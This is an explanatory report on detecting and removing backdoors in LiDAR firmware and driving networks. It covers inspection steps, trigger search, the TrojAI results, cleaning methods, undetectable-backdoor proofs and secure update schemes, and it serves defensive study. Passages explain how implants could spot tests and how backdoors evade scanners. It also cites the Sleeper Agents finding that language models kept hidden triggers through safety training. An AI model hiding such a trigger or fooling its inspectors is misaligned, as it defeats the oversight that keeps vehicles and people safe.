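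Storing audit logs costs little, but people have to read them. Tesla's investigators used audit logs to identify Tripp and interviewed him eight days after the second article appeared, but they already knew what had leaked. With a dormant backdoor, investigators don't know which entry to look for, and the log may show only that an authorised person made a permitted change. An insider who uses a colleague's login can also cause the log to record the wrong person.

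### When someone leaves

Before an employee leaves, the company should list the person's accounts, access tokens, keys and any passwords shared with colleagues. When the company gives notice, it should disable the accounts, replace the shared passwords and revoke the person's signing rights. The main drawback is that automated jobs often run under an employee's personal account and stop when it is disabled.

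In Lu's case, closing the account was the trigger. A company can reduce that risk by first disabling the account in a test copy of the system, and by having someone else review the account holder's recent changes. But closing an account leaves the person's code in place, so a date-triggered implant in a LiDAR could still activate years after its author left.

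## Can inspection find malicious code in a sensor?

Inspection can find malicious code in a LiDAR, but only if the examiners can read the firmware, and most buyers can't. Companies usually rely on certificates and teardowns, which don't show whether the firmware contains malicious code. Even a thorough review can miss a backdoor that looks like ordinary signal processing. Its result also applies only to the firmware version the examiners saw.

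A careful integrator could examine a new sensor in eight steps, beginning with paperwork and ending with the chips. The costs in the last column are rough estimates for one sensor model, because prices for this work are rarely public.

| Step | Access needed | Best at finding | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier questionnaire | Supplier's answers | Careless practices, unknown subcontractors | Days |
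| Certificates and documents | Supplier's paperwork | Missing security processes | Days |
| Bill of materials | Supplier's list of components | Known flaws in third-party software | Hours to days |
| Firmware extraction and binary analysis | Decrypted firmware and permission to analyse it | Hidden commands, date checks, unexplained code | Weeks to months |
| Source review with a matching build | Source code and build tools | Malicious source code, or code added during the build | Months |
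| Penetration testing | A working sensor | Weak passwords, unprotected updates | Weeks |
| Network monitoring | A working sensor | Unexpected connections | Days, then continuous |
| Chip examination | Sensors to destroy, ideally the chip's design | Undeclared chips, altered circuits | Months |

### What the paperwork covers

The integrator uses a questionnaire to ask the supplier who wrote the firmware, who can sign it and how updates reach the sensor. An honest supplier's answers may reveal a subcontractor the integrator had never heard of. A compromised supplier doesn't know the true answers, and a malicious one can lie, although a written lie may help the integrator in court later.

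FDD and Hesai disagree about cybersecurity certificates. ISO/SAE 21434 is a car-industry standard for managing cybersecurity risk from a product's design to its disposal. In May 2023, Hesai (2023) announced that it was the first LiDAR company to obtain a certificate under the standard, from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. FDD argues that most cybersecurity certification checks documents that the manufacturer provides, rarely includes a review of source code, and assumes the manufacturer is honest. Hallyburton and Pajic also write that the standard relies on vendors certifying themselves, but they cite FDD's memo for this, so it is not an independent finding.

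Hesai's announcement describes a certificate for how the company manages cybersecurity, which largely matches FDD's account. Hesai adds that it uses signatures, encryption and authentication to stop hackers from tampering with data, and these measures work against outsiders. A signature on the point cloud shows that nobody has changed the data since the sensor signed it, but an implant like Duke's could alter the measurements before the sensor signs them.

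FDD's description is less fair to the other audits. Hesai (2023) says that TÜV SÜD, another German testing company, audited its LiDARs for data security and examined its IT systems and contractors under a European car-industry scheme called TISAX. This went further than reading a manufacturer's documents, but Hesai does not claim that any auditor searched its source code for hidden functions. Hesai has also joined Nvidia's Halos inspection lab, but Li's statement about it in Just Auto's *Hesai joins Nvidia Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* concerns safety and reliability, not the absence of backdoors.

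FDD's best example is the leap-year failure, which Hesai's certifiers missed. It is limited evidence, because the affected sensors were old models and Hesai may have written their code before it had the certificate. An auditor of management processes also would not normally look for date errors. Still, the certificate was not proof that anyone had tested the code.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the software, hardware, or models and datasets in a product. It is most useful after someone else has found a problem. When the XZ backdoor was discovered, for example, a company with such lists could have looked up which of its products contained the affected version. The list doesn't help detect a few malicious lines in the supplier's own code, because the components' names and version numbers can stay the same.

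### Does Hesai publish its firmware?

Li claimed in July 2026 that Hesai makes its firmware publicly available, but the available evidence suggests that this did not mean source code, and that even the compiled firmware is not freely downloadable. Publishing the source code would answer much of the criticism.

In April 2025, Hesai's download page offered viewing software, manuals, 3D models, calibration files and utilities, but no firmware images or source code. For one short-range sensor, customers have to contact technical support to get upgrade files, which are "encrypted and signed", according to Hesai's *QT128C2X User Manual*. Someone who obtained such a file could not read the code without the decryption key.

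The legal notice in Hesai's *QT128C2X User Manual* (2023) forbids third parties from decompiling or reverse engineering the software unless Hesai or the law allows it, which suggests that the source code is not public. Carmakers usually cannot access a LiDAR's source code either, according to Startmag's *Autonomous driving, the collaboration between Nvidia and the Chinese company Hesai*, which summarises CNBC's reporting.

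Li may have meant the code that Hesai shares on GitHub, which includes drivers and development kits. This code runs on the customer's computer and unpacks the sensor's data, so reading all of it would reveal nothing about the code inside the sensor. Hesai may also have changed its practice since April 2025. If it hasn't, the claim seems to mean at most that customers can get compiled firmware on request.

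In *How can I upgrade the firmware of my LiDAR?*, Hesai's rival RoboSense also tells customers to consult its technical experts about firmware. Encryption has a legitimate purpose, since it makes it harder for competitors to copy the code and for hackers to look for flaws in it. But it also means that an honest examiner needs the supplier's help.

### Reading firmware without the source code

The examiners first need a decrypted copy of the sensor's software. If the supplier refuses to provide one, they can try to read the software from the sensor's memory chip, though it may be encrypted there too. They also need every piece of the software. The QT128C2X has three separately numbered pieces, including one for the sensor and one for the controller, so a clean result for one leaves the other two unexamined.

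A disassembler turns the binary into processor instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something like source code from those. The original comments are gone, and usually most of the names are too. An analyst looks for code that compares the date with a fixed value, accepts an undocumented command, or changes distances for no clear reason. When the supplier issues an update, the analyst can compare it with the previous version and concentrate on the functions that changed.

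Analysing the firmware is the first step in the examination with a real chance of finding a dormant implant, because the malicious instructions have to be somewhere in the firmware even if they never run during a test. They are hard to recognise, since a filter that discards a few too many echoes may look like a clumsy way of handling rain. Some LiDARs also process signals in programmable chips, whose configuration files describe circuits, so ordinary decompilers don't work on them.

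AI systems can reduce the work of inspection by doing much of the first reading, but people still have to investigate what the AI flags. Suppose the firmware has 5,000 functions, one of them malicious, and an AI system wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. If an engineer needs half a day to clear each of the roughly 50 false alarms, the review takes 25 working days. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it takes two or three days, which would make it practical to review every update. The AI system may also miss the malicious function, and it can't analyse code that the supplier won't decrypt.

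### Matching source code to the shipped file

Source code is much easier to understand than compiled code, because it normally includes the programmers' comments and their names for variables and functions. The supplier might let the integrator's engineers read it on a computer at the supplier's office, so that they can't take a copy away.

The review is of little use unless the engineers also confirm that the product contains the code they reviewed. They build the firmware from that source and compare it with the firmware in a sensor, after removing the signature and any encryption. If the files are identical, the supplier has not shown them clean source while shipping something else. The sensors should come from ordinary deliveries, not from a sample the supplier picked. If 1% of delivered sensors have altered firmware, checking 100 at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one,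 and checking 300 gives a 95% chance.

The first review of a sensor's code takes much longer than reviewing an update. For illustration, at 200 lines an hour, one engineer would need 1,000 hours, or about six months, to review 200,000 lines, but only ten hours to review an update that changes 2,000. An integrator should keep reviewing after the first round because the supplier's next update could introduce malicious code.

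A skilled attacker can write a backdoor that looks like a mistake. If reviewers find an error that makes the sensor miss distant pedestrians under unusual conditions, they can require a fix even if they never learn whether someone put it there on purpose.

Hallyburton and Pajic recommend independent firmware audits, along with vetting suppliers and buying from more than one. A supplier may accept an audit by a third party more readily than one by a customer who also buys from its competitors.

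### Attacking the sensor and monitoring its traffic

In a penetration test, specialists attack a working sensor as a hacker would. They might try to install an unsigned update, guess the password to its settings page, or send undocumented commands. According to its manual, the QT128C2X has a default password that customers should change and security settings that they can switch off, both of which are obvious places to start.

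Security testing is good at finding design weaknesses in a sensor and may turn up a hidden command, but testers are unlikely to activate a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) wants the United States to require LiDAR users to do this testing regularly, but doesn't say how much it would cost.

Network monitoring is cheaper, and any buyer can do it without the supplier's consent. The integrator records everything the sensor sends and receives and checks it against the manual. The QT128C2X's documented connections include those for commands, the settings page and clock synchronisation. An attempt to contact an unknown server would be a serious warning sign. But a sensor with Duke's implant would pass, because its traffic looks normal.

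### A teardown for storage and radios

Hesai's strongest technical reply came in November 2023, when it said that two outside testing companies, TÜV Rheinland and DEKRA, had disassembled and tested two of its sensors, the Pandar128 for robotaxis and the AT128 for driver assistance. Hesai says both companies confirmed that the sensors could not store images or transmit data wirelessly.

These findings make it much less plausible that a sensor secretly records a street and sends the recording to China by itself. However, data also leaves the sensor by cable, and another part of the car may have an internet connection.

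A sensor's small memory and lack of a radio have almost no bearing on whether it can be sabotaged. Suppose a LiDAR takes a million measurements a second and needs three bytes for each. One second of point cloud then fills 3 megabytes, while code to discard certain echoes might take up 3 kilobytes. A memory far too small to hold a second of recording could still have plenty of room for the code. The lack of a radio doesn't rule out remote activation either, since the Duke implant was activated by light.

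Li's more recent statement that the sensors have no onboard storage, as Quartz reported it, is too broad if taken literally. The QT128C2X manual describes downloadable logs, an upgrade history and a count of total operating hours, all of which the sensor has to store. The 2023 claim that the sensors cannot store images is narrower and easier to defend.

### Examining the chips

A teardown can show which chips are on the circuit board, but finding a hardware trojan means looking inside them. Examiners can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the intended design. This destroys the chip, so it shows nothing directly about the others in the shipment. It also requires a trustworthy copy of the design, and the company that has the design may be the one under suspicion.

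Inspectors may also need the manufacturer's permission to open a sensor. Hesai's *OT128 User Manual* (2026) prohibits customers from disassembling the sensor without the company's written agreement. As with the ban on decompiling, a large customer could negotiate an exception more easily than an independent researcher.

The 2023 teardowns are also becoming outdated. In November 2025, Hesai unveiled the Fermi C500, a main control chip it designed itself (Hesai, 2025). TechInsights' *2026 Beijing Auto Show* (2026) reports that Hesai, Huawei and RoboSense have all announced sensors whose chips combine more functions. Custom chips are a normal way to cut costs, but an examiner can't compare one with an identical chip bought from another company.

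### Running the clock forward

Hallyburton and Pajic chose not to use a date to trigger their implant, partly because, they argue, testing before deployment reveals such a trigger. They didn't test this claim. Testing reveals the trigger only if someone tries the right date, and evidently nobody did so before Hesai's leap-year failure.

The QT128C2X manual suggests how a bench test could miss such a fault, though it covers one sensor in the QT series, which may not be the version that failed. The sensor takes the real date from an external clock on the vehicle's network. Without one, it starts counting from an invented date such as 1 January 2000. A tester who plugged the sensor in without the clock would have to leave it running for 59 days from that date to reach 29 February. Even with the correct date, a test in 2023 would not have exposed a fault that depended on 2024 being a leap year.

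The solution is cheap. The tester connects the sensor to a clock that can be set to any date, and runs it through the moments when software tends to fail:

- the nights before and after 29 February in a leap year, and the same nights in an ordinary year;
- the change of year, including the 366th day of a leap year;
- 19 January 2038, when a common way of counting seconds since 1970 runs out of room in 32 bits;
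- November 2038, when the 10-bit week counter in older GPS signals next returns to zero;
- 49.7 days of continuous running, after which a 32-bit count of milliseconds starts again.

The tester also has to compare the sensor's timestamps with the reference clock. In 2024 the sensors kept measuring, so they would have passed a test that only checked for a healthy point cloud. The test should include the driving computer. To look for sabotage, the tester can also put a dummy pedestrian in front of the sensor and check that it still appears in the point cloud on every date tested.

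An attacker could set a backdoor to trigger on any date, not just one that software tends to mishandle. Testing every day for the next 15 years means about 5,500 dates, which takes less than four days at one minute each. If the backdoor were active for only one particular hour, testing every hour would take about three months with one sensor or nine days with ten. The attacker might also make the implant check for signs of a test, such as a date that jumps ahead by years while the count of operating hours barely changes. Running the clock forward would have exposed the 2024 fault and would probably expose a crude date trigger, but a careful attacker could evade the test.

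### Why testing can't rule out a secret signal

A tester can try every date that might trigger an implant, but there can be too many possible signals to test. A 40-bit code, for example, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Trying them all at 0.4 seconds each, the duration of the Duke trigger, would take about 14,000 years, and the tester would first have to know how the attacker encoded the signal. An implant could also require both a date and a signal, in which case running the clock forward would not reveal it.

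Testers might detect a badly designed trigger because it activates by accident. Sunlight occasionally activated the Duke implant, so running sensors outdoors for a long time is a reasonable extra test. If stray light set off an implant once every 1,000 hours on average, 20 sensors running outside for ten days would have a 99% chance of at least one activation. The tester would need a second, trusted sensor pointed at the same scene to notice it, and a longer trigger signal could make accidental activations too rare to find. For a well-designed trigger, examiners have to find the code that recognises the signal, so they again depend on the supplier letting them read the firmware.

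## Can a backdoored network be found or cleaned?

Defenders can sometimes find or clean a backdoored network. In contests, the best scanners can usually tell a backdoored camera-based detector from a clean one. There is very little evidence either way for LiDAR networks. Cleaning a network tends to weaken a backdoor but also lower the network's accuracy, and no practical method can confirm that no backdoor remains.

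Most of the numbers come from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. The organisers trained 19,264 networks, planted backdoors in about half of them, and challenged research teams to write scanners to detect the backdoored ones. A government laboratory then ran the scanners on networks the teams had never seen.

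The main score, AUC, is the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect scanner scores 1.0.

### Working backwards to the trigger

A scanner can try to reconstruct a trigger that nobody has told it about. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, made this approach well known. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network put every image in that class. The patch consists of a mask m, which sets where it covers the image, and a pattern p, which sets its colours:

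altered image = (1 − m) × image + m × p

The scanner starts with a random patch and adjusts m and p step by step to minimise

Σ L(f(altered image), target class) + λ × size of m

As before, f is the network and L measures the error in its answer. The number λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The network's weights stay fixed.

The scanner then compares the sizes of the patches for all the classes. To make a clean network classify every image as a speed limit sign, a patch might have to cover much of the picture. If one class needs only a patch the size of a Post-it note and every other class needs a far larger one, the network probably has a backdoor.

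Running the full search for every class is slow. K-Arm, a method from a TrojAI team, focuses on the classes that look most promising as the search proceeds. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older scanner.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme. But it relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and a colour filter over the whole image is neither. Attackers can also hide a backdoor from this kind of search, and one TrojAI team designed a training method that does so without making the backdoor less effective.

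### Classifying networks by their weights

A scanner can also examine the weights without running the network. To build such a scanner, a team collects many networks that it knows to be clean or backdoored, calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, and trains an ordinary classifier on those statistics to tell the two kinds apart.

The order of the neurons makes it harder to detect a backdoor from a network's weights. Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in different orders, so the thousandth weight in one may not correspond to the thousandth in the other. One team dealt with this by sorting each layer's weights by size. For a set of networks that recognise German traffic signs, each trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. Sorting made detection worse when the networks had all started from the same public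 model, because their neurons already lined up and sorting disrupted that alignment. In one such case the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

Access to the model that a network was fine-tuned from generally helps the defender. For example, an integrator that buys a fine-tuned version of a public model can subtract the public weights and examine only what changed. This doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the public model.

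Weight analysis works less well as networks grow, because a backdoor can be spread across more weights. It also has to learn from networks already labelled as clean or backdoored, and TrojAI gave the teams 144 of these in one object-detection round and 121 in the other. An integrator with a single 34-billion-parameter driving model cannot train a hundred more for comparison. That model is also larger than any in TrojAI, where the largest had 9 billion parameters.

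### Unusual activity inside the network

A trigger has to override the network's normal answer, and this can leave signs in the activations, the values that neurons produce as the network runs. In some backdoored image classifiers, researchers found neurons in early and late layers that were active together, as if the backdoor had made a shortcut between them. In backdoored language models, the trigger word drew the network's attention away from the rest of the sentence.

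Many of these signs appear only when the input contains the trigger or something close to it, so scanners often combine this method with trigger reconstruction. In one exception, simulated agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and backdoored agents valued lava differently from clean ones even in ordinary scenes. A scanner based on this difference reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on a new type of grid without any adjustment.

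A team at Boston University looked for backdoors by measuring how much each part of an input contributed to the network's answer. This detected backdoors in software that identifies malicious PDF files, with an AUC of up to 0.99. The team warns that the method may not suit object detection, where triggers usually don't stand out in this way.

### Why detectors and point clouds are harder

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, whereas an image classifier outputs one label per image, so a backdoor in a detector can delete, add, move or relabel boxes. It can affect every object of a class or only the object that carries the trigger. In one TrojAI example, a patch on a zebra made the network miss that zebra but still detect the rest of the herd.

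The scanner therefore has to search over many more possibilities. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another, and the scanner also has to search over which of the many boxes in each scene to target. Several older scanners needed an average of 50 hours to check one detector, far more than the ten minutes TrojAI allowed.

ODSCAN, from a team led by Purdue University, stayed within the limit by trying all the boxes for a few steps and then pursuing only the promising ones. It also searched only for polygon-shaped patches, because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily apply a filter to a whole street. This restriction makes sense for stickers, but the search would not cover an arrangement of traffic cones.

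Point clouds add two further problems for a scanner. In an image, it can adjust a pixel's colour gradually and check whether the wrong answer becomes more likely, but in a point cloud it also has to choose how many points to add and where. Many LiDAR networks then sort the points into cells, which interrupts the calculation of how moving a point slightly would affect the result. Parsons and Li faced this second problem as attackers and avoided it by designing their trigger on a different network that works directly on points. A defender has less freedom, because the scanner has to examine the suspect network itself.

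The other problem is that a trigger can depend on what an object is made of, because a LiDAR records how brightly a surface reflects its laser. In the MOBA experiments, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the coated "Baby on Board" sign set off the backdoor in the camera-LiDAR network 96% of the time, while similar signs in copper and aluminium did so 78% and 37% of the time. A scanner that reconstructed the right shape with the wrong brightness might therefore detect only a weak effect and pass the network.

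### TrojAI's two object-detection rounds

The table gives the AUC of several methods in TrojAI's two rounds on camera-based detectors. A dash means Reese and colleagues report no result.

| Method | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (ODSCAN and a variant) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Simple classifier on the weights | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Histograms of the weights in each layer | 0.88 | – |
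| Wider set of weight statistics | – | 0.75 |
| Pattern of wrong labels under candidate triggers | – | 0.76 |

A simple classifier applied to the network weights did as well as trigger reconstruction in the first round, which used two network designs and one dataset, but little better than chance in the second, which used three designs and several datasets. A real buyer's situation is closer to the second round, or harder, because the supplier chooses the design, the data and the trigger.

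Across 594 detectors from the two rounds, ODSCAN classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. This result is the best evidence that scanning a driving detector could work. Parsons and Li consider trigger reconstruction ill-suited to detectors, partly because a detector outputs a set of boxes, but the result weakens that argument because ODSCAN worked on detectors despite this. The result does not address their other objection, that a three-dimensional physical trigger is much harder to search for, because TrojAI included no LiDAR networks.

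The contest may also have favoured the scanners by using very reliable backdoors. In a later round on language models, the organisers accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.0. When the organisers tried those four scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, though, AUC typically dropped by less than 0.05. An attacker who wants to cause a crash somewhere in a large fleet might accept a backdoor that works one time in three.

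### When a scanner raises the alarm

Clean networks can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of green could then make it misclassify an image, although nobody planned this. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans and describe false alarms as a problem throughout the programme.

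ODSCAN has the same difficulty. It could find patches that worked more than 50% of the time on clean detectors, while the triggers it reconstructed from backdoored detectors often worked only 50–70% of the time. It therefore also had to use the network's confidence in each box to tell clean detectors from backdoored ones.

False alarms matter much more outside a contest, because real backdoors are presumably rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1 network in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 networks, the results would be:

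| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged networks (1.8%) have a backdoor. If half of all networks had backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the networks flagged by the same scanner would have one.

If one in 1,000 networks is backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flagged networks to be backdoored. TrojAI was too small to show whether any scanner achieves this. The February 2023 round had 185 test networks. If about 90 were clean, a scanner that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3%.

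A second scanner helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the example, about a quarter of the networks flagged by both would then be backdoored. But a natural trojan may well cause a false alarm in both. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a network or ask the supplier about it, but poor evidence for an accusation.

### Screening the training data

An integrator that has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In activation clustering, engineers train the network, run every training example through it, and record the activations in one of the last layers. They divide the examples of each class into groups with similar activations. Ordinary stop signs and stop signs with a sticker may form separate groups because the network recognises them for different reasons, so a small separate group is worth inspecting.

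Spectral signatures, a related method, finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and gives each example a score:

score = (v · (a − average of a))²

Here a is the list of activations for one example and v is that direction. Engineers discard the highest-scoring examples and train again. Other methods monitor training, because networks often learn poisoned examples unusually fast.

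Parsons and Li explain why these methods would probably work poorly against MIRAGE. The attack leaves no wrong annotation to find. The trigger is a small part of a scene full of normal objects, which dilutes its effect on the activations. The methods are also designed for one label and one list of activations per example, whereas a detector handles many objects at once.

Discarding suspicious scenes can also remove far more clean data than poisoned data. MIRAGE poisoned 16 of 3,260 scenes. If engineers discarded the most suspicious 5%, they would lose 163 scenes, at least 147 of them clean, and could still miss some of the poisoned ones.

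A filter could search for the physical trigger, which Parsons and Li suggest building from very reflective parts. They point out that road signs also produce very bright echoes, so a simple brightness limit would flag too much. A density check might work better against the digital version of their attack, which added about 1,000 points to an object at any distance, whereas a real object returns fewer points as it gets further away. A physical trigger would also return fewer points with distance, so this check would not distinguish it from an ordinary object.

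Parsons and Li ran no defence experiments, so all of this is argument. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not test MOBA against a dedicated backdoor defence either. Their attack still worked despite ordinary robustness measures, such as transforming the training scenes and sampling their points. They ran no comparison without those measures, so it is unclear whether the measures reduced the success rate.

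### Checking each scene on the road

A car could also check for triggers while it drives. STRIP, a method for image classifiers, blends each incoming image with several others and compares the classifier's labels for the blends. Blending makes the labels vary for a normal image, but an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the attacker's label. The method is less suited to a backdoor that makes an object disappear, because there is no false label to persist.

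For point clouds, the obvious defence is to clean each scan by removing isolated points, thinning it out or rotating it slightly. Parsons and Li note that distant pedestrians and cyclists consist of only a few points, so aggressive cleaning may delete them. Researchers designed many of these filters for single objects with a few thousand points, but a driving scene has around 100,000.

False alarms are also a problem here. If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of scans and the LiDAR produces ten scans a second, the car loses a good scan about every ten seconds. A car can tolerate one missing scan, but it can't stop every time the monitor rejects one.

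### What removal costs

The simplest way to clean a network is fine-tuning, which means training it further on data the integrator trusts in the hope that it gradually stops responding to the trigger. But this may do little to remove the backdoor, because the trigger never appears in clean data and so the backdoor never causes an error for training to correct.

In pruning, engineers run clean data through the network and delete the neurons that are hardly ever active, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. Fine-pruning adds a round of fine-tuning to restore accuracy lost to pruning.

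A more drastic method, selective amnesia, trains the network on clean images with random labels until it no longer performs its normal task or responds to the backdoor trigger. The network then relearns the normal task from a small set of correctly labelled images. Engineers can also use clean data to distil the network into a new one, although some backdoors can survive this.

TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

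fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a method cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In a round on image classifiers, the teams had to treat every network without knowing which had backdoors. A simple form of pruning left the attack working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean networks to 51%. SRI International, a research institute, did much better by keeping the original network and adding a second one that corrects its activations as it runs. The attack then worked 7% of the time, and clean networks kept an accuracy of 98%. However, SRI had trained the correcting network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and an integrator would rarely have such a set.

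Backdoors were harder to remove from language models, which matters for driving models built on them. The best fidelity score on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52.

If backdoors are rare, the damage that cleaning does to networks without them is a serious drawback. In the 1-in-1,000 example, an integrator that cleaned every network would make 999 of them slightly worse to treat one. For a car, a small loss of accuracy on every trip could be more dangerous than an unlikely attack. Parsons and Li attribute a six-point fall in LiDAR mAP mostly to extra training, which suggests how much accuracy careless fine-tuning could remove.

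Backdoors can also survive attempts to remove them. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, described by Reese and colleagues, language models kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training. Training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Mingli Zhu, Siyuan Liang and Baoyuan Wu showed in 2024 that backdoors in image networks that seemed to be gone were often only dormant, and that a slightly altered trigger could reactivate them. A low attack success rate after cleaning therefore shows that the original trigger no longer works well, but a similar one still might.

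Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. Training a network from scratch on trusted data is more dependable than trying to clean a backdoored one, if the integrator can afford it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical scanner can detect certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They imagine a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a network.

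The first construction uses a digital signature. The company adds a hidden check to the network, which changes the answer only if tiny details of the input contain a valid signature. Only the company has the key needed to sign inputs. A customer testing the network on inputs would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor, which cryptographers believe would take an impossibly long time. The customer might still notice the hidden check by studying the network's structure.

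The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the weights and training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks whose training begins with a large set of random numbers. The company chooses those numbers so that they contain a secret pattern, then trains the network honestly. The customer would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible to distinguish them from truly random numbers.

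So no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor, and a clean scan never proves that a network has none. Real backdoors may still be detectable. The driving attacks in the literature used poisoned data, which doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be undetectable, and TrojAI's scanners caught many backdoors planted this way. The stronger proof also doesn't cover the deep networks that cars use to detect objects.

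The signature construction would be hard to use from the roadside, because a printed sticker seen through rain can't deliver exact input values to the network. Malicious firmware in a sensor could deliver them, so the two kinds of backdoor might be combined. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this combination, which would also require a malicious supplier or an insider with control of the whole training process.

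### Cleaning without detecting

A defender can try to neutralise a backdoor even if it is impossible to find. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can sometimes be done with a guarantee.

A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function g, so that g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r). The defender wants the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger. Instead of giving x to the network, the defender picks a random r, asks for the answers to x + r and to r, and subtracts:

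g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x)

Each query to the network is random on its own, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the network is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each subtraction is correct at least 98% of the time, and the median of many repetitions is almost certainly correct. This method doesn't tell the defender whether the network had a backdoor.

The guarantee requires the correct answers to follow a known mathematical rule. The 2024 paper covers linear functions, polynomials and one other family. No such rule is known for finding pedestrians in a street. Adding a random scene to a real one and subtracting the lists of boxes would produce nonsense. For a driving detector, removing a backdoor without first detecting it currently means using methods like SRI's, which have good results on traffic signs but no mathematical guarantee.

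## How can a car check that its parts run approved code?

A car can check cryptographically that a part runs exactly the code its maker approved, and main driving computers commonly do this every time they start. Sensors often have less protection, and few LiDAR units yet prove to the rest of the car which code they are running. These checks do not show whether the approved code is harmless.

Four bad components help to show what each check can do:

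- LiDAR firmware that someone altered on its way to the car
- LiDAR firmware that already contained malicious code when its maker signed it
- a poisoned detection network with a valid signature
- an altered calibration table, which a LiDAR uses to turn raw measurements into accurate directions and distances

### Secure boot

In code signing, the maker calculates a hash of the firmware, uses a private key to produce a cryptographic signature from it, and attaches the signature to the file. The device calculates the hash itself and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved this exact file.

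An attacker who could replace the public key, or the code that does the checking, could make any firmware pass. Manufacturers therefore put both in parts of the chip that nobody can rewrite, which together form a hardware root of trust. In secure boot, this permanent code checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the application. *Secure Boot Feature* (Schweizer, 2023) describes such a chain in a Siemens controller. The factory burns the first key into fuses on the chip, and software updates can replace the keys for the later stages.

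With secure boot, a device checks its own firmware only when it starts, and it doesn't prove the result to other devices. A LiDAR with secure boot would reject firmware altered in transit, but the driving computer would receive no proof that the check took place.

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains how manufacturers can set up secure boot on the company's driving computers, revoke a key, and safely bypass the check for diagnostics. Hallyburton and Pajic identify three gaps in firmware protection. The first is that the main computer's protection doesn't extend to the sensors, which may have no secure boot or signature check of their own.

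Sensors probably differ in how they check their code. Hesai says its LiDARs have secure start-up and secure upgrades. Ouster describes its Rev8 sensors, released in 2026, as "cybersecure to ISO 21434", but little can be learned from that about how they start. Ouster's *Firmware Update* tells users to download a file, upload it through the sensor's settings page and wait about two minutes for a restart. It also tells them not to install an older version, but it doesn't explain whether the sensor would refuse one, or whether it checks a signature. An integrator can find out by trying to install an old file and a slightly altered one.

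### How Uptane limits the damage from a stolen key

If one key signs every update, a thief who steals it can send malicious firmware to every car. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, divides signing among several keys. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that many in the industry consider Uptane the de facto standard.

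Uptane uses two servers. The Image repository holds the firmware files and signed details about them, such as each file's size and hash. People manage it, and they keep the most important keys offline. The Director repository chooses which files each car should install. It works automatically, so most of its keys have to be online, where an attacker could reach them more easily. A unit that performs Uptane's full verification installs a file only if the signed details from both repositories match.

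An attacker who steals the Director's online keys can tell cars what to install, but only from files that the Image repository has also approved. The attacker can still do some harm, such as withholding updates or combining versions that don't work together. If the carmaker has raised a file's release counter, the attacker can't make the car install an old version with a known flaw, because the car rejects a file with a lower number.

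If the attacker steals a LiDAR supplier's key instead, they can use it to sign only that supplier's files, not brake firmware. They would also have to get the malicious LiDAR firmware into the Image repository and have the Director select it.

To protect the most powerful keys, Uptane suggests requiring five of eight administrators to sign changes to the list of trusted keys, and three of four keys to approve the main list of firmware files. Signed files also expire, some after a day, so an attacker can't keep showing a car an old list to hide a security fix. The car needs a trustworthy clock to check expiry dates, and Uptane advises against using GPS because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals.

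Small processors may use partial verification, which checks only the Director's signature. An attacker who has the Director's signing key and can send messages on the car's internal network could install malicious software on these processors. A LiDAR processes about a million measurements a second, so it should have enough computing power for full verification, and an integrator can reasonably require it.

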